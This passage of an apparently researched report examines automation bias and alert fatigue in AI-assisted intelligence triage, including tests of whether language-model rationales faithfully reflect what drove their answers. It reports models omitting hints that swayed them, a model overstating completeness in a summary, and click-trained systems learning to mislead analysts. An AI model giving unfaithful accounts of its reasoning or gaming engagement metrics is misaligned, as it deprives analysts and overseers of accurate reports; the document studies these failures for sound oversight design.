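The account also fits most of the other results. The fraud explanations gave the analysts more to read but did not settle whether the cardholder had made the purchase. In the Danish drone search, people could already make a judgment from the picture within seconds. It is less clear whether the account fits the radiologists' results. Comparing a scan with known cases is a kind of check, but its value depends on whether those cases resemble the patient in the ways that matter.

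The theory is arguably hard to disprove, because if an explanation fails, the theory's defenders can always say it did not make the answer verifiable enough. Researchers could address this by first measuring how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and how often they are right when told to check. They could then use the theory to predict, before running the main experiment, which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

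Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging reliance. If only the outcome matters, accepting a wrong flag is always a mistake. The alternative is to judge whether accepting it was a sensible policy given what the person knew. By that standard, a hurried analyst who follows software more accurate than they are makes no error, even when a particular flag is wrong. The same answers in an experiment can therefore count as over-reliance by one standard and good judgment by the other.

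The most recent broad review, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), covers 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025. It finds that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen unjustified trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti also consider the demands of checking an answer an important factor, which agrees with Fok and Weld.

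Together, these results suggest that explanations are most likely to expose a wrong flag when a full check would take too long and the explanation points directly to something the analyst can test. A note that the label "military site" comes from a 2019 map does this if a current image is one click away. A heat map over a cylinder still leaves the analyst to decide whether the cylinder is a missile tube. Even the map date would help little if the deadline left no time to open the newer image.

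### Tests with working intelligence analysts

The experiments so far involved students, fraud analysts, emergency workers and members of the public. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) studied professional imagery analysts. Hood, who was at the American agency responsible for satellite imagery analysis, recruited 75 people with a background in the field, 47 of whom finished. They averaged about eight years' experience.

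The analysts counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite pictures, with a number suggested by an AI. One group saw only the suggested number. The other saw a large table of statistics for six models, each with its own estimate, and learned to find the best model by comparing two measures of fit. The group with the table averaged 3.9 counting errors and the group with the single number averaged 6.1, a statistically significant difference.

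This result is encouraging, and the participants were analysts, but it doesn't show that they got better at rejecting wrong advice. Hood generated the suggested counts at random around the true count and did not report results separately for good and bad suggestions. Counting cars also differs from judging a flag, because a count can be slightly off, while a flag that identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher is either right or wrong.

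It is also doubtful that the table worked as an explanation, because the output was artificial and couldn't show how any software had really counted the cars. The table may instead have helped by showing analysts that the models disagreed, which would give them good reason to count carefully. In the sample screen, the six models estimated 4, 6, 7, 8, 24 and 26 cars in the same car park. Analysts with the table did not follow the AI's number measurably more or less closely than the other analysts, so the experiment can't settle what made them more accurate.

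In a second experiment, business analysts and editors from the US intelligence agencies counted errors in a text. Those who could choose between a simple and a detailed version of the AI's advice were more accurate than those who had no choice, whichever version they picked. Hood suggests that having a choice may matter more for accuracy than the amount of explanation. That could help agencies design screens, but it doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong.

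None of these experiments compared working intelligence analysts' decisions with and without explanations, using flags the researchers knew to be true or false. Agencies may have run such a test and kept the results secret. Without a published test, the claim that explanations help analysts dismiss false alarms rests on studies of other people doing other tasks, and those results are mostly discouraging.

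The missing experiment could take as little as 100 hours of analysts' time. Suppose analysts accept 20 percent of false flags. To test whether explanations cut that to 10 percent, researchers would need roughly 200 false flags with explanations and 200 without. They would need about as many true flags to see whether analysts also began to dismiss real launchers. At a precision of 8 percent, that means 2,500 flags for each version. At 72 seconds a flag, 40 analysts could check all 5,000 in two and a half hours each. The researchers would need more flags if each analyst's decisions tended to resemble one another. A third version with fake explanations, like those in the fraud experiment, would add 50 hours of analysts' time.

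## Can a language model's explanation be trusted?

In most of the experiments so far, either software computed the explanation from a model or researchers prepared it. Newer systems often use a language model that summarises the evidence, raises the flag and then writes a fluent explanation for it, called a rationale.

A feature weight is calculated from the model that produced the score, but a language model's rationale is more generated text. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, so if an analyst asks why it flagged a ship, it writes a plausible answer. That answer may match what led to the flag, but nothing guarantees it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, treat such text as an account of why an answer is correct, which may differ from why the model gave that answer.

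A rationale can be unfaithful in two ways, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model judges whether a compassionate man of 54 or a woman of 26 with good problem-solving skills is better qualified as a nurse, and favours the woman by 74 to 26 percent. If her sex affected that answer but the rationale mentions only her skills, the rationale is incomplete. Similarly, a rationale for Christo's risk score could list his phone calls but omit that his surname had raised the score.

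### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers usually can't observe the true cause of a large model's answer, so they introduce a known one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, depending on the model. An earlier test that Young extends found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025.

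These models first write out their working, which users often don't see, and then a final answer. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5 percent of the workings but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the working. In either case, an analyst who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

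The wording of a request can hint at an answer, as when an analyst asks which items in a cargo could serve a nuclear programme. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing for this kind of influence by changing the hint, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the verdict and the rationale change. An agency could submit the same shipping documents with a neutral question and with one that implies suspicion. It would have to repeat each version several times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different answers and explanations to an identical question.

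In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. They took problems that a small model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On school maths problems, the model followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time. In nearly all other cases, it continued as if the wrong step weren't there. On harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9 percent of the time.

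On an easy question, the written steps may have little effect on the answer, so checking them reveals little about where it came from. On a hard question, the answer depends more on the steps. Jia and Mu consider this a problem too, because an error spreads before an automatic monitor can step in. But this dependence helps an analyst reading a finished report, because a wrong step on a hard question is good reason to suspect the conclusion. The planted errors also resemble a practical danger, such as a mistranslated message that enters the model's working. The three models in the study were small, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

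A model's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's inner workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and concludes that models' explanations of their own answers do help. Suppose a model writes that it flagged a ship because the tracking signal was off. If the analyst can then correctly predict that the model will also flag fishing boats with broken transmitters, the explanation has revealed a class of false alarms, though it doesn't show what this ship is carrying.

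In some systems, a conventional model computes the score and a language model turns the feature weights into prose. The weights limit what the language model can accurately write, but they don't fully determine it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), some language models commented on a person's race more often for some races than for others. In one comparison, relabelling non-white applicants as white cut the rate of such comments from 38 to 10 percent. Two people flagged for the same reasons could therefore receive different explanations.

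### How people respond to convincing wrong answers

Unfaithful reasoning would do less harm if readers could tell when the conclusion was wrong. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI assistant answered each question, correctly or incorrectly, and gave its answer alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

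| What came with the answer | People agreed with correct answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with correct and wrong answers alike. Links increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a triage system needs. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came alone, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it came with an explanation.

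Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes, readers will have this clue to a wrong answer less often.

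*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people relied on them too much and judged claims less accurately than people who saw retrieved passages or no evidence. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but was not clearly better than showing only the passages.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open in the same window. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 35.5 percent of the wrong verdicts without a written explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

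Access to the documents probably helped, since 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. The answer options may also have helped, because participants could reject the AI's verdict without endorsing the opposite one. Yet explanations still discouraged checking, as only 55 to 57 percent of participants with written explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent of those without. Skipping a document did no measurable harm in this experiment, but in intelligence work an analyst who skips one could miss evidence that contradicts the report.

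### A warning and a hopeful case in the CIA's journal

The June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, contains both a warning about generative AI and a more hopeful account. The warning is that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts short of time may accept uncritically. The models can also influence which possibilities an analyst considers, so they may do harm before there is a draft to check. The warning is based on argument and not on measurements, though the experiments on wrong explanations support part of it.

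*We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026) is the more hopeful account. Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, gave a language model a 1960 article about computers in intelligence and asked it to compare the article with today's debate about AI. The model summarised the text, found the themes that still apply and quickly produced a usable draft. But without supervision, it made everything sound slightly more complete than it was. Malphurs warns that orderly paragraphs and an air of confidence "are easy to mistake for judgment", and still recommends such models for summarising sources, comparing texts and testing wording.

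This was one person's trial with one short article, which that person could read in full and compare with the draft. An analyst who asks for a summary of 3,000 intercepted messages can't check it that way. The recommendation is therefore safest for material that somebody has read or could quickly look up.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, compare drafts with the profession's standards, and triage and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis added that the software would not do the analysts' thinking. But key judgments are the main conclusions of a report, so an analyst who receives a draft of them starts with a conclusion and has to find reasons to change it. In *Emergent Intelligence*, an optimistic plan for teams of people and AI, Grunspan, Smith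 and VanderVeen (2025) also expect officers to take on the job of verifying AI output. How well officers can do that depends on the information that comes with each claim.

### A cargo claim with and without the manifest

Suppose a language model reads the papers of a cargo ship and writes this paragraph:

> The ship is probably carrying equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. Its cargo includes 40 vacuum pumps, which such plants need in large numbers. The buyer is a company founded last year that shares an address with an engineering firm. The ship also switched off its tracking signal for six hours.

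Everything after the first sentence could be true. To check the claim about the pumps, the analyst would have to find them in a 600-line manifest in a foreign language, which might take 40 minutes.

Now suppose the same claim comes with a picture of one line of the manifest and its translation: "Line 212: 40 vacuum pumps for milking machines. Buyer: Green Valley Dairy Cooperative." The analyst can read this in 20 seconds and see what the paragraph left out. If a check is worth up to 20 minutes of the analyst's time, as in the earlier example, the analyst will skip the 40-minute search but read the line.

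The line gives the analyst something to investigate, such as whether an enrichment plant could use this model of pump and whether the cooperative owns any cows. It doesn't prove that the cargo is harmless, because a smuggler could also write "milking machines". The paragraph offers only reasons for suspicion, and it would read the same if the pumps really were for enrichment. Officials also found that the report about the Chinese ship was false once they went back to the underlying intelligence.

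### How citations fail

A citation is useful only if it leads to a real record that supports the claim. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ChatGPT invented medical sources and AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations or made statements that their sources didn't support. Software that retrieves a document before answering has a real document to cite but can still misread it.

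Partial support is harder to notice. If the model writes that the ship carries "40 vacuum pumps for an enrichment plant" and cites line 212, the link works and the number is right, but the line contains nothing about enrichment. A claim can also match its source when the source is wrong. A report that cited the American database entry for the school in Minab would have accurately repeated a false record. Three citations may look like strong support even when all three documents repeat the same informant's claim. Citations also don't show what the model left out, such as an invoice from a manufacturer of milking machines.

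Even good citations don't help readers who never open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 percent of the time when they clicked and 24 percent of the time when they had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. Most of their answers were still wrong, even though the sources were generally accurate. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

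Software can easily check whether a quoted passage appears word for word in the cited document, which would expose invented quotations. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgment, and an agency with thousands of claims to check may be tempted to give that job to a second language model.

### When a second model reviews the first

A second model can remove an error only if it is right where the first is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that both models accept:

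p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated, which leaves only the first term, and 1 if the two models make exactly the same errors.

Suppose a model screens 10,100 reports of suspicious cargo, 100 of which are true. It flags 90 of the true reports and 1,000 of the false ones, or 10 percent. A second model also flags 10 percent of all false reports, and it keeps 81 of the 90 correct flags. The table shows how many false flags remain for different correlations between the two models' errors.

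| | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No second model | 1,000 | 8% |
| Second model, correlation 0 | 100 | 45% |
| Second model, correlation 0.26 | 334 | 20% |
| Second model, correlation 0.36 | 424 | 16% |

When the second model's errors are correlated with the first's, it still removes more than half of the false flags, but it leaves three to four times as many as it would if the errors were independent. It also discards nine correct flags.

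The correlations in the table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on true and false claims. Using a method that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim, because the accuracy of each model mattered more. When the researchers used the models' written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests used pairs of opposite claims, one of which is always false. In triage, where nearly all candidates may be false, agreement between two equally good models would be even weaker evidence that a candidate is true.

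The paired claims can also reveal some errors when the truth is unknown. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. An agency could ask separately whether the pumps are for a dairy and whether they are not. But this check won't detect the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

More accurate models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

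Models built in quite different ways can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two fast models that return only probabilities, then looked at how language models judged the cases where the fast models were most confidently wrong. In these cases, the language models repeated 96 percent of one fast model's errors and 86.5 percent of the other's, although independent errors would have matched only about half the time. Much of this work involved rating essays and chatbot replies, so some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent standard that differed from the human raters'. Such differences have less room to affect factual judgments, such as those about cargo.

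Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent votes. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. An analyst who reads that nine models confirmed a finding should therefore treat them more like two sources than nine. Even so, a panel can outperform each of its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, where 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 votes.

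A reviewing model should be less likely to repeat the first model's errors if it receives different information, such as the buyer's tax records instead of the same shipping papers. It may be more likely to repeat them if it reads the first model's persuasive paragraph. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims independently, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that the other wrote. The CIA's plan to compare drafts with professional standards would be such a case. The comparison could be good at finding unsourced judgments, but it is less likely to discover that the pumps are for a dairy.

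## What else reduces false alarms and careless acceptance?

Several remedies for false alarms and careless acceptance don't require explanations from the software. A second model can review the first model's flags and remove false ones before an analyst sees them. Agencies can also raise the threshold for flagging, merge related flags or wait for another sensor to confirm a detection. Other remedies change what the screen shows, the order in which analysts work, or how their organisation trains and checks them.

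### Raising the threshold

The number of launchers a unit finds depends on its software and its analysts together:

launchers found = launchers present × sensitivity × share of true flags that analysts pursue

A higher threshold lowers sensitivity, but analysts may pursue a larger share of the flags because a larger share are right. Suppose that at a low threshold the software flags 95 of 100 launchers, but also flags so many milk tankers that analysts pursue only half of all flags. They find about 48 launchers. At a higher threshold the software flags 80 launchers, but if analysts pursue 90 percent of the flags, they find 72.

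Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, studied people who responded to alarms while doing another task. They compared two yes-or-no alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold, and two alarms that showed several levels of likelihood. People working with the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest real events, even though that alarm missed more on its own than the others did.

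Wickens and Colcombe recommend the opposite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. They argue for accepting more false alarms because systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. But the system that people did better with produced four false alarms for every miss. The million-vehicle example has about 1,000 false alarms for every miss, so their result doesn't support a threshold that low.

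Raising the threshold also gives analysts more time for each flag. Ten analysts on an eight-hour shift have about 29 seconds per flag if there are 10,089 flags, but four and a half minutes if there are 1,060.

### Filtering, merging and second sensors

A filter suppresses some flags after the detection software raises them, without changing the software itself. It usually learns from analysts' past decisions which flags are likely to be harmless. According to Ndichu and colleagues, designers of working cybersecurity systems typically let the filter suppress less than 2 percent of real threats, and remove as many other alerts as they can within that limit.

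One filter in their survey cut false positives by 53 percent. Suppose a filter did the same to a queue of 90 correct and 1,000 false flags, but also removed 2 percent of the correct ones. About 88 correct and 470 false flags would remain, and precision would rise from 8 to 16 percent. An analyst would have about half as many flags to review, but would still see about five false flags for every correct one.

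Merging combines flags that probably have the same cause, so that a tanker parked in front of a camera for an hour produces one flag instead of hundreds. DeepCASE, a program in the survey, groups security alerts that were preceded by similar events, and an analyst then labels each group as a whole. It cut the analysts' workload by about 90 percent in its test. However, an analyst who dismisses a group also dismisses any real attack in it that happened to resemble the false alarms.

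These methods have had little testing in real work. Of the survey's 87 core studies, only nine used real alerts from a security operations centre or a system in operation. Ndichu and colleagues class six of the nine, or 7 percent of the 87, as peer-reviewed tests of a method that involved analysts. Four of those six share authors with the survey. The results the survey gives for the six mostly cover how many alerts the software removed or how accurately it sorted them, not whether analysts became less tired or made better decisions.

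Filters also work poorly when moved to a new environment. A filter may learn that one computer is always harmless because it runs the organisation's own security scans, but that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. A military filter trained on one desert campaign could have the same problem in the next war.

Requiring a second sensor works differently because it adds information. Suppose that in the million-vehicle example a radar confirms 90 percent of the correctly flagged launchers and 5 percent of the wrongly flagged vehicles. That leaves 81 launchers and about 500 false flags, so precision rises from 0.9 percent to 14 percent, but nine correctly flagged launchers are lost.

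The 5 percent figure is the weak point of that calculation because it applies to vehicles that have already fooled the camera. A long metal cylinder may fool a radar too, and decoy makers try to fool both. Sensors that measure unrelated things, such as a truck's shape and its radio signals, are less likely to make the same mistake. If losing nine launchers is unacceptable, the unit can keep the unconfirmed flags and put them at the bottom of the queue.

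### Alarms that show likelihood

A yes-or-no alarm looks the same whether a vehicle's score barely crossed the threshold or the vehicle is almost certainly a launcher. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that showed how likely a real signal was. They found such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to their mental load.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested the idea on 44 students in the simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). Each student handled 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and could not check the alerts. Every version of the alarm raised 68 alerts and detected faults equally well, but the alerts came in one, two or three colours. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average responses, assuming students could not tell true from false alerts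 of the same colour.

| Colours | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts answered | Faults repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 43% | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | Red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

The extra colours significantly reduced needless repairs, but the difference in missed faults was too small to rule out chance. In the version with two colours, about 15 of the 29 alerts for real faults were yellow, and students ignored most yellow alerts, so the cry-wolf effect had moved to the weaker alerts. Ignoring them was reasonable in the experiment, where students lost as many points for a needless repair as for a miss, but it would be dangerous if half of the launchers set off only yellow alerts.

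Students with three alert colours treated yellow almost as if there were no alert. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the benefit came from effectively raising the alert threshold, and the later experiment by Zirk and colleagues supports this. Other results are mixed. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with likelihood information answered fewer alarms but more of the true ones, especially under a heavy workload. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage of three levels over two.

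Graded alarms seem most useful when people can also check the underlying data. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people performed best with both. With a yes-or-no alarm, access to the data improved their decisions about alarms but hurt their other work, presumably because they checked too many alarms. Their other work did not suffer with the graded alarm.

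The colours are only as reliable as the score that determines them. The badly calibrated Air Force program would have marked most of its mistakes red, and people rarely question red alerts.

### Letting the software decide some cases

Software could also decide the easy cases alone and leave the rest to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online fact-checking. A language model estimated the probability that a statement was true, and people could search the web before they answered.

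If the model estimates that probability at x, following the model gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The software should decide alone wherever people who see its estimate would be right less often. In a first experiment with 1,501 people, they were right less often when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, they did better than the model alone. When x was 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time.

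A second experiment compared five arrangements. The times are averages over all statements, and a statement the software decided alone counts as zero.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Correct | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | Its exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
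| Software decides confident cases | Its exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Software decides confident cases | Nothing | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Letting the software handle the cases it was confident about saved more than half of people's time and improved accuracy. Its advice on the remaining cases then made no measurable difference. Three levels also worked as well as an exact probability, which supports using simple graded flags.

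People in this experiment gave too much weight to their own information, which is the opposite of automation bias, so it helped to take away the cases where the AI's confidence was high. The method also relied on good calibration. Agarwal and colleagues could ensure this because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers, but no military has that many verified photographs of enemy launchers.

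Their calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. When software screens a million vehicles, nearly all of its confident decisions are that a vehicle is harmless, and a threshold already lets it make those decisions without human review. Letting it confirm launchers without review would remove the person who might notice a mistake before a strike. The experiment is therefore a good argument for automatic dismissal but not for automatic confirmation.

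### Making analysts think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three on online workers and analysed results from 199 of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

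When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people given a forcing step. The forcing steps raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 percent. But people without any AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing steps reversed less than half of the loss in accuracy.

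Across all questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 57 percent with them and 56 percent without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the suggestion was correct fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, apparently because people rejected some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

These drawbacks matter more when time is short. A 30-second wait would use over 40 percent of the 72 seconds per decision that army leaders hope for with Maven. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex. The improvement was mostly among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and they also liked these systems less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

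Answering first is also awkward in triage, because the flag reveals the software's answer. A unit could show analysts the image without its label, mixed with images the software had not flagged, and ask what the vehicle is. Analysts would then spend time on images nobody needs to see. Answering first also doesn't fully prevent careless acceptance, since the West Point cadets did so and still followed some wrong advice.

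Adversarial questions prompt analysts to give reasons against the conclusion. The analyst with the report on the Chinese ship might have had to answer "What harmless cargo would fit this manifest?" before sending the report on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier findings that making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduces over-reliance, but that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

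Intelligence analysts already have a method of this kind, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they look for evidence against each possible explanation. Shea (2021) says in a MITRE opinion paper, *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias*, that the process is cumbersome and that analysts often skip it on short tasks. If they had to use it on every flag, they would probably copy their answers. It makes more sense for the few flags that are about to become reports or targets.

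Which choice requires the extra work also matters. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong emissions figures when rejecting a figure meant typing in the right one. Requiring the extra work for acceptance instead should make people reject more. That would be useful for a target list, but on a queue of mostly false flags it would give tired analysts another reason to dismiss a real launcher.

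### Training, test items and audits

Practice and feedback didn't remove the problem in the experiments that provided them. Before the main task, the students with coloured alarms practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after every mistake, and then learned exactly how often each colour was right. Those who had only red ones still ignored 30 of 68 alarms. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, yet in the first experiment 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true.

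Training on a particular system's weaknesses is more promising, since the signals collector did well by learning which outputs to doubt. But it can also create unjustified trust, as explaining the aid's errors did in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. A course should therefore teach how often the system is wrong and include practice on incorrect flags.

Planted test items give analysts that practice during normal work. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The method should counter the rare-target effect by making targets more common, and it also measures performance, because the right answers are known. In the million-vehicle example, planting one launcher for every 20 flags would raise the share of launchers in the queue from 1 in 112 to about 1 in 18, and checking the planted launchers would take about 17 extra hours.

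A unit could also plant false alarms with persuasive explanations to test whether analysts accept them. It would need a reliable way to withdraw each test item as soon as an analyst responds, because a planted alarm about a launcher could do more harm, if it reached a commander, than the false threat on the aircraft carrier. Analysts may also learn to recognise artificial items and become good only at finding those.

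In an audit, a second person checks a random sample of the flags that analysts dismissed. Audits use real cases but need a large sample when targets are rare. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss 45 of the 90 flagged launchers, along with all 9,999 false flags. An auditor would have to check about 650 dismissed flags to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one launcher, which would take nearly 22 hours at two minutes a flag. Checking 100 planted launchers takes about three hours, and if analysts find 80 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent.

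An audit that finds no mistakes can therefore be falsely reassuring. Sampling more heavily from dismissed flags with high scores would help. Auditing vehicles that the software never flagged is almost hopeless, because only about one in 99,000 is a launcher.

There is only limited evidence that more time per flag helps. In the emissions experiment, total time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for differences between participants, Beck and colleagues found that slower people were more accurate and caught more errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Slower people may have just been more careful, and extra time doesn't help someone who can't tell what the figure means. The chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues are better evidence that time pressure does harm, because an additional task brought back the cry-wolf effect.

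### When a system learns from clicks

Filters and ranking systems often learn from what analysts do with earlier results, as DARPA planned for VIRAT. Stray (2023) explains in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* how this can go wrong in software that recommends reports. The software has no direct measure of whether a report was useful, so it uses clicks or ratings instead.

Suppose two reports are equally useful, but analysts click whichever is at the top of the list twice as often. The software treats the extra clicks as a sign of quality and keeps that report at the top for other analysts too, so the clicks now mostly reflect the software's earlier ranking.

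A more capable system could also change what analysts want to read. If seeing alarming reports about one country leads an analyst to click on more of them the following week, training for clicks rewards the system for showing them, even if no one designed it to mislead. Stray adds that the effect can spread to collection, because analysts who read more about a subject may ask for more intelligence on it, and the extra reports then make the subject look more important.

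Most of the evidence comes from simulations and social media, and Stray acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much recommendation software changes people's preferences in practice. But a filter that learns from analysts' decisions can cause harm without changing their preferences. If a tired analyst closes a flag on a launcher without opening the image, the filter learns to suppress similar flags. The shorter queue then looks like success, though analysts never see the next launcher. Ndichu and colleagues warn that models may pick up errors from decisions made under fatigue. They also want safeguards against blind spots that an attacker could create by controlling what the filter learns.

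Stray proposes having people rate a sample of the software's output for quality, for example with an existing scale based on the American analytic standards. An agency can use the ratings to test the software, or to train a model that predicts how people would rate the rest of the output. But skilled analysts' time is expensive, and it is unclear who would do the rating. Letting users adjust the software's settings is cheaper but less promising, since few people change them and people seldom notice their own bias. An agency can test filters in a similar way by checking a random sample of suppressed flags against other evidence, but as in any audit of rare targets, the sample would have to be large.

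### Remedies compared

The table shows the likely effects on fatigue and automation bias. The entries for second sensors, planted items and audits are based on reasoning rather than on experiments with analysts.

| Remedy | Alert fatigue | Automation bias | Does it trade one for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Reduces it | May increase it, as people check precise flags less | Yes, and the software misses more |
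| Filtering | Reduces it | May increase it, as people trust that nothing important is missing | Yes |
| Merging related flags | Reduces it | Little effect | No, but one mistake dismisses a whole group |
| Second sensor | Reduces it | May increase it, as agreement looks convincing | Partly, though the flags are also better |
| Likelihood levels | Reduces it for strong flags and concentrates it on weak ones | May increase it for strong flags | Yes |
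| Software decides confident cases | Reduces it | Leaves nobody to catch confident mistakes | Yes |
| Answering first, or a forced wait | May increase it through extra work | Reduced it in one experiment, not in another | Yes |
| Adversarial questions | May increase it through extra work | Probably reduce it | Yes, unless kept for important flags |
| Training on a system's errors | May reduce it | May reduce it, but can also create unjustified trust | Depends on the content |
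| Planted test items | Probably reduce missed targets | Reduce it if they include false flags | No, but they take time |
| Audits of dismissed flags | Reveal it, given a large sample | No direct effect | No |
| More time per flag | Reduces it | Probably reduces it | No, but it takes more analysts or fewer flags |
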